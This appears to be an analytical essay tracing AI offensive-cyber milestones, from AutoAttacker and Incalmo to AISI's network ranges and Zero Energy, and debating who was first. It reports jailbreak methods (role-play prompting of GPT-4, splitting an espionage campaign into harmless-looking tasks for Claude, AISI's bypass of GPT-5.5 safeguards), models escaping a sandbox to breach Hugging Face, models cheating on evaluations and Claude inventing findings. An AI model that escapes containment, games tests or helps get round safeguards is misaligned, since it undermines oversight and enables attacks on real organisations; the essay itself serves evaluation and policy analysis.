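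Mythos Preview wrote nearly a dozen exploits for Linux, each combining two to four flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. It couldn't use any of the Linux flaws it found to break in over the network, and it failed to exploit a flaw it had found in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. In several browsers it found and combined flaws on its own, but Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more damaging. One result of this joint work was a web page that could give an attacker access to the visitor's operating system.

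### How much of this was new

Anthropic called Mythos a "watershed moment" for security. Critics replied that cheaper models could find the same flaws. Epoch AI tried to settle the argument in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) by considering finding flaws and exploiting them separately.

Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of exploitation tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some of the tests came from independent groups, including AISI, which found a significant improvement in simulated attacks on whole networks. The jump in exploitation ability is therefore well supported even without Anthropic's own tests.

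The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws entering the public catalogue was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and Epoch AI pointed out that older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

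One of Anthropic's tests gives a fairer comparison, because both models had one run at each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds, at least twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took over none. This suggests that Mythos Preview was also better at finding flaws, but by a much smaller margin than in exploiting them. However, each Mythos Preview run may have used more tokens.

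Critics most often cite AISLE's reply to Anthropic. AISLE tested eight open models on the FreeBSD flaw, and all eight detected it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. But AISLE had isolated the relevant code for them. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than searching hundreds of files without knowing whether they contain one. A model that labelled all code vulnerable would also pass this test, so a good version needs to include harmless code. One of the eight, Qwen3 32B, rated the flaw as extremely severe but then classed it as impossible to exploit.

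flyingpenguin raised another objection. FreeBSD's faulty code has a common ancestor with code at MIT, whose developers fixed the same mistake in 2007. Mythos Preview could have learned about that fix in training. Anthropic had argued that finding unknown flaws rules out memorisation, and this argument is weaker when a close relative of the flaw was already public. Even so, the model had to notice that FreeBSD's copy still contained the mistake, which people had overlooked for 17 years.

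The security researcher Niels Provos offered stronger evidence for the critics on the blog of APNIC, the organisation that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. Provos had added the faulty OpenBSD code himself in 1998. He pointed Claude Sonnet 4.6 at that code, and it identified the flaw but couldn't test it. Opus 4.6 then reproduced the crash with some manual steering. Because Provos knew where the flaw was, this again showed that the models could recognise a flaw, not that they could find one unaided.

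After improving his harness, Provos used it to search for unknown flaws and found them in four widely used open-source projects. Opus 4.6 found one in a media program. GLM 5.1, an open Chinese model, found an 18-year-old flaw in another project and wrote a program to confirm it. A search with a Claude model cost between $30 and $150. The harness ran the searches without steering, though Provos helped with some of the later checks. The results show that models weaker than Mythos Preview can find old, serious flaws, but not that they can find as many.

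Provos made less progress with exploits. Claude refused to write one for the 18-year-old flaw, so he divided the work into seven steps, and it completed two before refusing again. Because Claude stopped by refusing, this result is little evidence of whether it could have finished.

### Late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's tests on current software and hardware, up from 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The challenges test both skills together, and a model can get in through either an unknown flaw or a known one.

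| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular predicted how difficult each challenge would be, and its labels seem unreliable, because both models did better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones. The overall improvement doesn't depend on the labels.

GPT-6 Astra also found and exploited several unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. One, in the latest version of a widely used open-source database, let anyone who could reach the database over a network run commands with the server's rights. Another, on an up-to-date phone, let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. The database result is more convincing than the browser exploit from the same assessment, which didn't have to escape a sandbox. Irregular hasn't named the affected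 products because their makers may still be preparing fixes. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

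## Breaking through a whole network without human help

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one machine, but the data or equipment they want is often on another. The attacker uses the first machine, called a foothold, to reach a second, and the second to reach a third. Security specialists call this lateral movement.

An AI agent reaches this milestone when it starts with a foothold in the network or less, moves through at least two machines besides the one it starts from to reach a goal set in advance, and chooses the steps itself. People can pick the network and the goal and build the harness, but they can't tell the agent what to attack next.

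### How a network differs from one machine

The agent that took over Happe and Cito's test machine in 2023 had no other machines to attack. On a network, an agent has to discover which machines exist and which of them can communicate. It may find a password on a web server and have no use for it until it reaches a database hours later.

Small error rates also add up, so an agent that does well on separate tasks can still fail at a whole attack. If an attack has 32 steps and the agent gets one try at each, with a 95% chance of success, its chance of finishing is 0.95³², or about 19%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 72%. This is only a rough guide, because real agents can often retry a failed step.

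To reach this milestone, an AI agent has to choose its steps in response to what it finds. The WannaCry worm spread through networks around the world in 2017 with nobody steering it, but it does not qualify because it used the same attack on every machine. An agent whose instructions already contain the route does not qualify either.

Attacks that meet this definition can still differ in four ways:

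- The agent may start outside the network, inside it without a login, or with an employee's password. Testers call a start from inside an "assumed breach".
- Defenders may be watching for intruders, or nobody may be.
- The network may be a simulation or a live one, like those that real attackers have broken into with AI's help.
- The harness may only run the model's commands, or it may supply ready-made attacks and work out possible routes.

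### AutoAttacker's single jump

*AutoAttacker* (Xu, Stokes and colleagues, March 2024) made the earliest of the main claims. The team, from the University of California, Irvine, and Microsoft, wanted to automate what human attackers do after they get into a company's network. They built a small simulated network of Windows and Linux machines. The Windows machines belonged to a domain, a group of computers in which a server called the domain controller manages accounts and permissions. Anyone who controls that server can usually control every machine in the domain.

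GPT-4 initially refused most hacking requests, so the researchers told it to play the role of an autonomous attacker. They gave it 14 tasks, such as stealing passwords and planting ransomware, and ran them three times each. With the model's randomness set to zero, 41 of the 42 runs succeeded. The paper's text calls this a perfect score, but its table includes one failure. GPT-3.5 failed most tasks, and two Llama 2 models failed all of them.

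One task was "pass the hash", in which an attacker steals the scrambled form of a password and uses it to log in to another machine without working out the password. The agent began with control of a Windows 10 machine and got into the domain controller in all nine runs. Xu and colleagues compared their system with three earlier ones, including PentestGPT, and wrote that none of those had attacked across machines.

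Reaching the domain controller, a valuable target, took only one jump, and the researchers had done much of the planning. They ran the 14 tasks separately and reset every machine before each one, so mistakes couldn't carry over. They also turned off the antivirus software. In the main tests, they gave the agent detailed instructions, which in at least one task named the hacking tool to use.

In another version, the agent got only a brief goal but could reuse commands that had worked in simpler tasks, which the researchers had chosen as preparation. When it had neither the detailed instructions nor the saved commands, it failed the ransomware task in all three runs. AutoAttacker therefore showed that a model could make one move between machines with help, but not that it could find its way through a network.

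### Incalmo and its layer of commands

In January 2025, five researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and one at Anthropic made a much stronger claim in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks* (Singer, Jain and colleagues, 2025). They built ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. For one, they used a public report to reproduce the network that hackers broke into at the credit agency Equifax. Another was inspired by the attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. The agent started outside the network and had to copy out all the important data or take control of certain machines.

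The team first tried three models with a simple harness that ran whatever commands the model wrote, on a machine with common hacking tools. Each model had five trials on each network, for 150 trials in all. In the only trial that achieved anything, Claude Sonnet 3.5 copied one of 25 files.

The models often wrote commands that couldn't help, such as attacks on flaws that didn't exist. When they had the right idea, they often got the details wrong. The researchers measured both problems in a later version of the study, with newer models. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of the tasks they attempted were irrelevant, and the models carried out 6% to 41% of the relevant ones incorrectly.

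Incalmo is a layer of software between the model and the network. The model can give it five kinds of general order: scan a network, search a machine for information, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, and copy data out. Incalmo turns each order into exact commands. It also records everything discovered during the attack and can list possible routes to a target.

With this layer, models got at least some of the target data or machines in nine of the ten networks, and all of the targets in five. In an example from the later version, Claude Sonnet 4 attacked the Equifax-like network. It scanned the network from outside and took over one web server, which was a dead end, then a second, where it found passwords stored in plain text. It used these to get into the databases and copied the data out through a web server. Incalmo could copy the data from all 48 databases in 54 minutes.

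Singer and colleagues removed parts of the layer to test how much of this success came from it. Without the five general orders, none of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks, even though the models could still use 19 ready-made smaller actions, such as exploiting one particular flaw. Without access to the record and the list of routes, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

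On three networks, the team also replaced the ordinary code that carried out the orders with agents based on Claude Sonnet 3.5. When these agents handled all five kinds of order, the attacks failed on all three networks. When an agent handled only one kind, the attack could still succeed, depending on the kind. Each agent could take at most ten actions per order, so a higher limit might have helped.

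The model therefore chose where to go, while conventional software did most of the hacking. This still meets the definition, because no person chose the steps and the route wasn't fixed in advance. Incalmo established the milestone in January 2025 for a language model with a specialised harness. The study is also good evidence that models of the time couldn't do it without one.

The networks contained only known flaws, nobody was defending them, and the first version of Incalmo had just five exploits. The researchers later expanded the test to 40 networks. With Incalmo, Sonnet 4 got at least one target in 37 of them and every target in nine. With the best ordinary harness, it got at least one target in only three. Incalmo failed on three networks where the agent needed to scan again from inside, apparently because the model failed to infer that a scan from a different place could give a different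 result.

Models needed this kind of help for about another year. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could copy all the data out of the Equifax simulation using only a command line and standard hacking tools. January 2026 is a better date than January 2025 for when a model could do the work itself, though Anthropic was reporting on its own product.

### Attacks on a practice Windows network

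Happe and Cito (2025) published *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* in February 2025, a month after Incalmo. Their agent started inside GOAD (Game of Active Directory), a free practice network with deliberate weaknesses, and took over accounts without human help. Active Directory is the Microsoft system many companies use to manage accounts and permissions.

An attacker moves through such a network by taking over accounts, but that isn't the same as reaching a set goal. A companion report with the same title, *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026), reproduces the agent's instructions, which were to collect as many accounts as it could. They also included the location of a list of common passwords, suggestions for using it, and a warning to be careful when judging whether a login had worked.

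These hints help much less than Incalmo's ready-made attacks, so Happe and Cito's study is better evidence of what a model could do with ordinary tools. The model carried out an important part of a network attack but probably fell just short of the milestone. Outsiders can check the study unusually well because the two researchers released their code and run logs.

Horizon3.ai sells an automated penetration tester called NodeZero. In 2025 the company said that NodeZero was the first AI to take over the whole of the same practice network, GOAD, rather than just some accounts, and that it did so in 14 minutes. The claim may be true if "AI" includes any software that plans its own attacks.

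However, Horizon3.ai was already selling NodeZero before ChatGPT existed, and conventional software can follow many of the known routes through Active Directory. It is therefore unclear how much a language model contributed to the result. GOAD and full solutions to it are also public, so a company's engineers can prepare for GOAD's weaknesses, and a model's training data may have included descriptions of them.

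### ARTEMIS on a live network

All these networks were built for practice. In December 2025, a team from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the AI security company Gray Swan published the results of a trial on a live university network with about 8,000 machines. The team's agent, ARTEMIS, competed against ten professional penetration testers and several other AI agents.

ARTEMIS found nine genuine flaws, and 82% of its reports were valid. It came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. One version cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. The other agents did worse than most of the humans, which again shows how much an agent's performance depends on its harness.

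Nobody had arranged this network to suit an AI agent, so ARTEMIS's success is better evidence about real organisations than any simulation. But the university's staff knew about the trial and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. ARTEMIS also had a different task. It had to find and demonstrate as many flaws as possible, and it could do very well at this by breaking into many machines separately. The trial therefore didn't reach the milestone, even though it was more realistic than the tests that did.

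### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's cyber ranges provide the clearest series of results, because the institute has given the same network to many models. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent begins with no login details and has to find flaws, steal passwords, move between the sections and finally get into a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

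In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It got through 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so a higher one would probably have raised its score.

Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. One success is enough to show that a model could complete the range, but with so few attempts, small differences between models are meaningless.

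GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish, with two successes in ten attempts, according to The Decoder. AISI had published that evaluation by 30 April, when Willison (2026) linked to it. In May AISI gave the figure as three in ten. Either figure is too close to Mythos Preview's first result to say which model was better. GPT-5.5's success showed that a second company's model could do the task, but the range and the tester were the same.

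AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, but neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 could complete it in April. Both got stuck on the ordinary computers that lead to the industrial equipment, so the test showed little about whether they could attack the equipment itself.

AISI reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and raised its score on The Last Ones to six in ten. The earlier version, which had the same name, had failed Cooling Tower about a month before, so a date for a "first" should specify the model version.

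AISI noted that these ranges had no active defenders and lacked some of the defensive software that companies commonly use. The model also was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms on a real network, and it started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

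A model's average number of steps is also hard to interpret. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the open model GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5. It matched the stronger Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. The step count doesn't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain such a long attack.

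Open models are still relevant because they are cheap and anyone can remove their safeguards. A full run on the range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for either Opus model. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but didn't get as far.

### A second tester

The consulting firm Booz Allen ran its own network tests on several models in 2026. It judged them by traffic records and security logs rather than the models' own reports. This is a useful precaution because AISI has caught models cheating in its cyber evaluations.

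The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Mythos took administrator control of the domain in every attempt that started with an employee's stolen login. It was also the only model to break in from outside without a login and take over the domain. Mythos scored 80 overall, followed by Grok-4.5 with 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 46.

Booz Allen used a different network and scoring method, so its result confirms AISI's finding about Mythos better than more runs on The Last Ones would. The ranking of the other models is less reliable, because the scores partly reflect the harness. The article's headline indicates that adding a cheap piece of software was enough to change the ranking.

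### Zero Energy

The builders of The Last Ones had arranged its flaws into a route, so one could object that the model had only followed a path people had laid for it. The objection mostly doesn't apply to AISI's next major range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026.

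Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many of the practices security specialists recommend.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
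|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 74%. This result is therefore much more dependable than the three in ten on The Last Ones. GPT-6 Astra's score counts only the runs that finished.

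GPT-5.6 Sol's failure suggests that the new range was much harder than the old one, The Last Ones, which the earlier GPT-5.5 had completed in some attempts.

The two successful models also worked in a way that Constantin says AISI had not seen on its ranges before. They formed theories about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. With Incalmo, by contrast, people had written the tools beforehand and the model only chose when to use them. The two models' behavior is also good evidence that they weren't following a script.

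AISI had expected the range to stay unsolved for much longer. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says that the speed of progress surprised the institute.

There are still reasons for caution. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup mistake gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The mistake makes Zero Energy somewhat less secure than its designers intended. The lack of a security team may matter more, because a 15-hour run would give defenders plenty of time to notice and shut out an intruder.

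AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could do with the public versions. But safeguards may not be a lasting obstacle. In April, according to The Decoder, AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a way to make GPT-5.5 comply with every harmful hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't check how well the final version worked.

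### Who was first

| Published | Work | Network | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Xu and colleagues | Small simulation | One jump, to the domain controller | Not reached |
| January 2025 | Singer and colleagues | Ten simulations | Five fully beaten, with ready-made attacks | Established |
| February 2025 | Happe and Cito | GOAD | Took over accounts | Probably not reached |
| 2025 | Horizon3.ai | GOAD | Whole network in 14 minutes | Model's role unclear |
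| December 2025 | ARTEMIS | Live university network | Nine genuine flaws | Not reached |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | Equifax simulation | All data copied, with standard tools | Extended |
| April 2026 | AISI | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 | Extended |
| April 2026 | The Decoder on AISI's test | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, 2 of 10 | Confirmed |
| May 2026 | AISI | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 | Extended |
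| December 2026 | AISI | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 | Extended |

Academics were the first to show that AI could break through a whole network without human help, as they had been with practice challenges and public flaws, although one of them worked at Anthropic. AISI showed that models could beat harder networks, using a test it had set before any model could pass it.

OpenAI and Anthropic can share the credit for AISI's results if they supplied their models for this kind of test, by analogy with the patent rule about inventions submitted for testing. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, which it could hardly have done without OpenAI's cooperation. It also tested Mythos Preview before its general release.

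OpenAI and Anthropic deserve credit for building the first models known to pass these tests, and AISI for establishing that they could pass. A company's own announcement would have been less convincing. AISI also published the failures of earlier models. Without those results, calling a model the first to complete the range would mean little, because nobody would know whether older models could have done it too.

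SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre helped to make Zero Energy a good test, but designing a test doesn't show that anything can pass it. SpecterOps also has commercial interests here. On its page *Cyber Ranges for AI*, it advertises its ranges as neutral and trusted by both AI developers and government evaluators. A developer that trained its models on ranges by the same designers might gain an advantage on AISI's test. There is no evidence that this happened, but future claims would be stronger if developers said which ranges they trained on.

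AISI's "firsts" also cover only the models it has tested. When it published the Zero Energy results, AISI said it expected to test models from other developers. Anthropic or Google may already have had a model that could solve the range. The order of AISI's results therefore depends partly on which companies give the institute early access, and when. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra share a publication date, so neither came before the other by that measure.

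All these claims assume a deliberate test. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and breached the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*. The breach was unintended, so "demonstration" is an awkward word for it.

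## Whether being first made a difference

Someone looking at the dates could argue that safety-motivated groups such as AISI and Palisade changed little by testing AI's hacking abilities:

1. Academics, companies or independent researchers showed most of the milestones first.
2. They would have done so even if no safety-motivated group had existed.
3. Confirming a result that people already know changes nobody's decision.
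4. So little would be different today without the safety-motivated groups.

Each of the first three claims is at least partly true. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because these groups also pay for other people's research and build tests that developers use, and both can make a difference.

### Whose work counts

Academics were the first to have a model solve practice challenges, exploit public flaws, help find unknown flaws, and break through a whole network. The fifth milestone, writing exploits for newly found flaws, is a partial exception. The best-documented first case is the smart-contract study published in December 2025, which came partly from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, though the security company XBOW may have been earlier.

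In this count, academics get credit for everything they published, whoever paid for it. Open Philanthropy, which also funds AI safety research, paid for part of Fang and colleagues' April 2024 study of public flaws. A world without safety-motivated groups would also lack that money, and nobody outside the team can know whether the study would have happened anyway. The US AI Safety Institute similarly contributed to CVE-Bench, the collection of public flaws that other academics later used.

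The claim that others were first is therefore mostly right about who did the work, but less clearly right about who made it possible.

### Discoveries made more than once

Sociologists have argued for a century about whether discoveries depend on the people who make them. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist and doesn't depend on a single inventor.

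Merton went further in "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961). A "multiple" is a discovery that several people make independently, and a "singleton" is one that only one person makes. Merton thought singletons were the unusual kind. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many of his discoveries unpublished when he died in 1810. Other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing about his.

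In a follow-up, Merton (1963) noted that historians, engineers, lawyers and many others had repeatedly pointed out the existence of multiple discoveries over the previous century and a half, so the idea of multiple discovery had itself been discovered independently several times.

The law professor Mark Lemley applied the idea to famous inventions in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011). Alexander Graham Bell filed for his telephone patent on the same day as Elisha Gray, who had worked independently. One history describes eight inventors of the steamboat, which is usually credited to Robert Fulton. Lemley gives several reasons why people so often invent the same thing at around the same time. Demand for a product draws many inventors to the same problem. A sudden change in supply, such as cheaper batteries, makes an idea practical for everyone at once. And people who have the same knowledge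 tend to take the same next step.

A new language model is this kind of change in supply, because thousands of people can start using it on the day of its release. Happe and Cito published their attack on a test machine in the same month as the PentestGPT team published its work. Protect AI, ZeroPath and Google all announced previously unknown flaws within two weeks of one another in autumn 2024. A thief used one of the flaws from the smart-contract study four days after the AI agents found it.

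But the historical evidence is less solid than it looks. Ogburn and Thomas's list of 148 multiples can't show what share of discoveries are multiples, because they didn't count the singletons. Lemley reports that 90% to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors, not copiers, but people sue only when someone else has similar technology, so this figure leaves out every invention that nobody duplicated. Merton's hypothesis is also hard to test, because people stop looking for a discovery once it is in print. A discovery that was about to become a multiple can therefore look like a singleton forever.

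In a 2011 reply on the patent-law website IPWatchdog, Lemley's critics called his scholarship unreliable and accused him of neglecting critical facts. A blog post, *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016), raised a more relevant objection, that Lemley had assumed "simultaneous" inventors had the same invention when often they didn't. The two SQLite flaws of 2024 are an example, because Google's was probably more serious than Team Atlanta's.

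Even so, somebody else would probably have reached most of the milestones in AI hacking before long, including those reached by the groups that were first. If Fang and colleagues had never tried GPT-4 on public flaws, another team would have. If Google had never looked at SQLite, some other agent would have found a serious flaw in another program. Anyone who dismisses AISI because others would have done the same work has to dismiss nearly everyone else in this history too.

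Lemley also suggests that competition can speed up invention, because inventors both hope for the reward and fear losing the race. If he is right, even a losing group can speed up a discovery by competing for it. DARPA found no flaws itself, but it set up such a race with AIxCC, and Team Atlanta's system found the SQLite flaw during the contest.

### How much earlier

Even if a discovery was going to happen anyway, the first group can still claim to have made it happen sooner. A demonstration's acceleration is the time between it and the next independent demonstration. Suppose Alder shows something in March, and Birch, unaware of Alder's work, shows the same thing in May. Alder's acceleration is two months, which is roughly how much longer the public would have waited without Alder.

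SQLite's maintainer fixed the flaw that Team Atlanta had found on 6 August 2024. Google published a different SQLite flaw, found by Big Sleep, 87 days later, on 1 November.

This figure compares the date of a fix with the date of a publication. The gap between the two fixes was 64 days, because SQLite's developers fixed the flaw Google found on 9 October. The gap between the two publications was at least 77 days, because Wheeler described the flaw Team Atlanta found on a public mailing list on 16 August.

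A more serious problem is that Google's discovery wasn't independent, because the flaw Team Atlanta found had inspired Google to look at SQLite. Without Team Atlanta, Google might have taken longer to find a serious flaw in real software, and in that case 87 days is too low. But Google had been developing its harness since at least June, so it might have found one just as soon in another program.

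The measured gap between two demonstrations is too short if the first inspired the second group to act sooner than it would have alone, and too long if the first discouraged others from repeating the result. Fang and colleagues published their study of publicly known flaws in April 2024, and Keeley's exploit followed a year later. Part of that delay may reflect a lack of interest in showing again what people already believed.

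The answer also depends on which later demonstration counts as the next one:

| Next demonstration | Time after Team Atlanta's | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ortega's OpenBSD flaw, public by 17 August | 1 to 11 days | Human role unclear |
| Protect AI's flaws, public by 21 October | 66 to 76 days | Different kind of flaw |
| Big Sleep's flaw, fixed on 9 October | 64 days, fix to fix | Not independent |
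| Big Sleep's flaw, public on 1 November | 77 to 87 days | Not independent |

The figures are ranges because the flaw Team Atlanta found could have become public on any date from 6 to 16 August. Ortega has also said that he published in June, which would make the acceleration negative and mean that Team Atlanta wasn't first. If independence matters most, Protect AI is a better successor to choose than Google, because it called its own discoveries the first and so probably hadn't heard of Team Atlanta's. Whichever row is right, Team Atlanta's head start was less than three months.

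Later head starts were sometimes even shorter. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and by 30 April AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. A lead of a few weeks is useful to a company selling a model, but it gives defenders very little extra time.

### Results that changed decisions

Confirming a result can change decisions if some people doubt the original, which is likely when the result comes from a company describing its own product.

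A later confirmation can change people's estimates more than the first announcement if it comes from a much more reliable source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minister thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model can attack company networks, and its developer announces that it can. If developers would announce this 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it wasn't, the minister's estimate should rise only to 60%, which is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30). An independent tester then confirms the claim. If such testers report success 90% of the time when the model has the ability and 5% of the time when it doesn't, the estimate should rise to about 96%. A minister who would pay for expensive defences only above 80% should therefore wait for the confirmation.

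Confirming a result has much less effect when the first result was already convincing. AISI's first published results, in May 2024, agreed with what academics had found about practice hacking challenges, and this seems not to have changed any decisions.

The claim also treats "AI can hack" as one fact that people either know or don't, but most decisions concern a particular model. Knowing that GPT-4 exploited simple public flaws in 2024 doesn't help a company decide who should have access to its 2026 model. Testing that model can help, even if the same test has been run on dozens of older models.

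Developers have given such tests a formal role in their decisions. OpenAI published a safety framework in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in 2024. Both companies promised stronger protections once a model passes certain thresholds of dangerous ability, including thresholds for hacking. But the developers run most of the tests themselves and decide what the results mean.

Government institutes have tested models before release since 2024. That year the UK and US institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for hacking skills, among other abilities. Both companies released their models. The releases are no evidence that the tests changed anything, but the tests may still have been useful, since finding no alarming ability is also a reason to go ahead with a release.

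In the clearest documented change, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's researchers found a way around them in April 2026. The update did not depend on whether AISI was the first to show that models can hack.

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is better evidence for the sceptic. The company limited access to selected organisations when it announced the model on 7 April 2026. AISI published its evaluation later that month, so the publication can't have caused the restriction. AISI may have shared results privately, but Anthropic had already found thousands of flaws in its own tests and seen a huge improvement in writing exploits, so it would probably have limited access anyway. The decision does show that testing for dangerous abilities can affect a release, although here the developer did the testing.

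AISI's evaluation helped others decide whether to believe Anthropic. Critics had called the restriction a publicity stunt, but AISI had no product to promote. It is harder to name a government or company that acted differently because of the evaluation.

### Proof and measurement

The first demonstration is the most valuable because it shows that something is possible. After one agent has broken through a simulated network, another success on a similar network mainly adds confidence in that result.

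Repeated measurement becomes more useful with each test. People planning defences need to know how fast AI's hacking ability is changing. A single success can't show this, but testing many models on the same tasks can.

In 2025 Anthropic argued that AI had become useful for hacking, based partly on systematic evaluations that showed cyber capabilities doubling in six months. At that rate they would grow fourfold in a year, so a company that set its defences by last year's models would be badly out of date. Anthropic didn't specify in its announcement exactly what had doubled, and twice the score on one test may mean little on another. Still, the evaluations supported a rough forecast, which a list of first demonstrations could not have done.

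When a group like AISI tests its tenth or twentieth model, it is measuring how well that model can hack under conditions the group controls, not showing again that AI can hack. The claim that confirmation is worthless therefore doesn't apply to these tests.

Without AISI, some other organisations would probably have done more of this testing. Irregular sells such tests to developers, Booz Allen has ranked models on its own network, and Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks. However, developers pay Irregular, and Epoch AI's index relies partly on AISI's results. AISI's combination of independence from the developers and access to their models before release would be the hardest part to replace.

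### The first detected attacks

A demonstration can also serve as a warning. Warning time is the period from the public demonstration of an ability to the first time anyone detects criminals or a government using it. Three cases, one from Anthropic and two from Google, allow a rough estimate of it.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the attackers used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. To get Claude to cooperate, they posed as employees of a security company running defensive tests and split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless on their own.

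People chose the targets and approved steps such as using stolen passwords to reach more machines. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude needed one to four hours to find a flaw, write an exploit and break in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. But Claude exaggerated its findings and invented some of them, including passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything.

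The closest earlier demonstration is Incalmo, which got through simulated networks in January 2025, about eight months before the attack Anthropic reported. The match isn't exact, because the attack targeted real organisations and people had to approve steps in it, which Incalmo didn't require. Anthropic named no victims and published no logs, so outsiders must rely on its account.

Google announced the second case on 11 May 2026. Criminals had prepared an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular web-based administration tool and planned to use it on a large scale. The flaw let someone with a valid password skip the second login check, because a developer had written the tool to trust certain requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports "high confidence" that an AI model helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. The exploit's code contained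 long explanatory notes, textbook formatting and a made-up severity score. Google told the tool's makers about the flaw and may have stopped the attack before it began.

The warning time depends on what the AI did. Google's report says AI was used to find the flaw, but CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* reports that Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, and his team hadn't yet determined whether AI had discovered it. If AI both found the flaw and wrote the exploit, the matching demonstration is the smart-contract study from December 2025, and the warning time was about five months. If people found the flaw and AI only wrote the exploit, the April 2024 study of public flaws is a closer match, and the warning time was about two years.

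Hultquist treated Big Sleep as the starting point, calling it the "watershed moment" when "we proved this was possible". He said it came two years earlier, though the gap was 18 months. Big Sleep hadn't written a working exploit, so it demonstrated only part of what the criminals later did.

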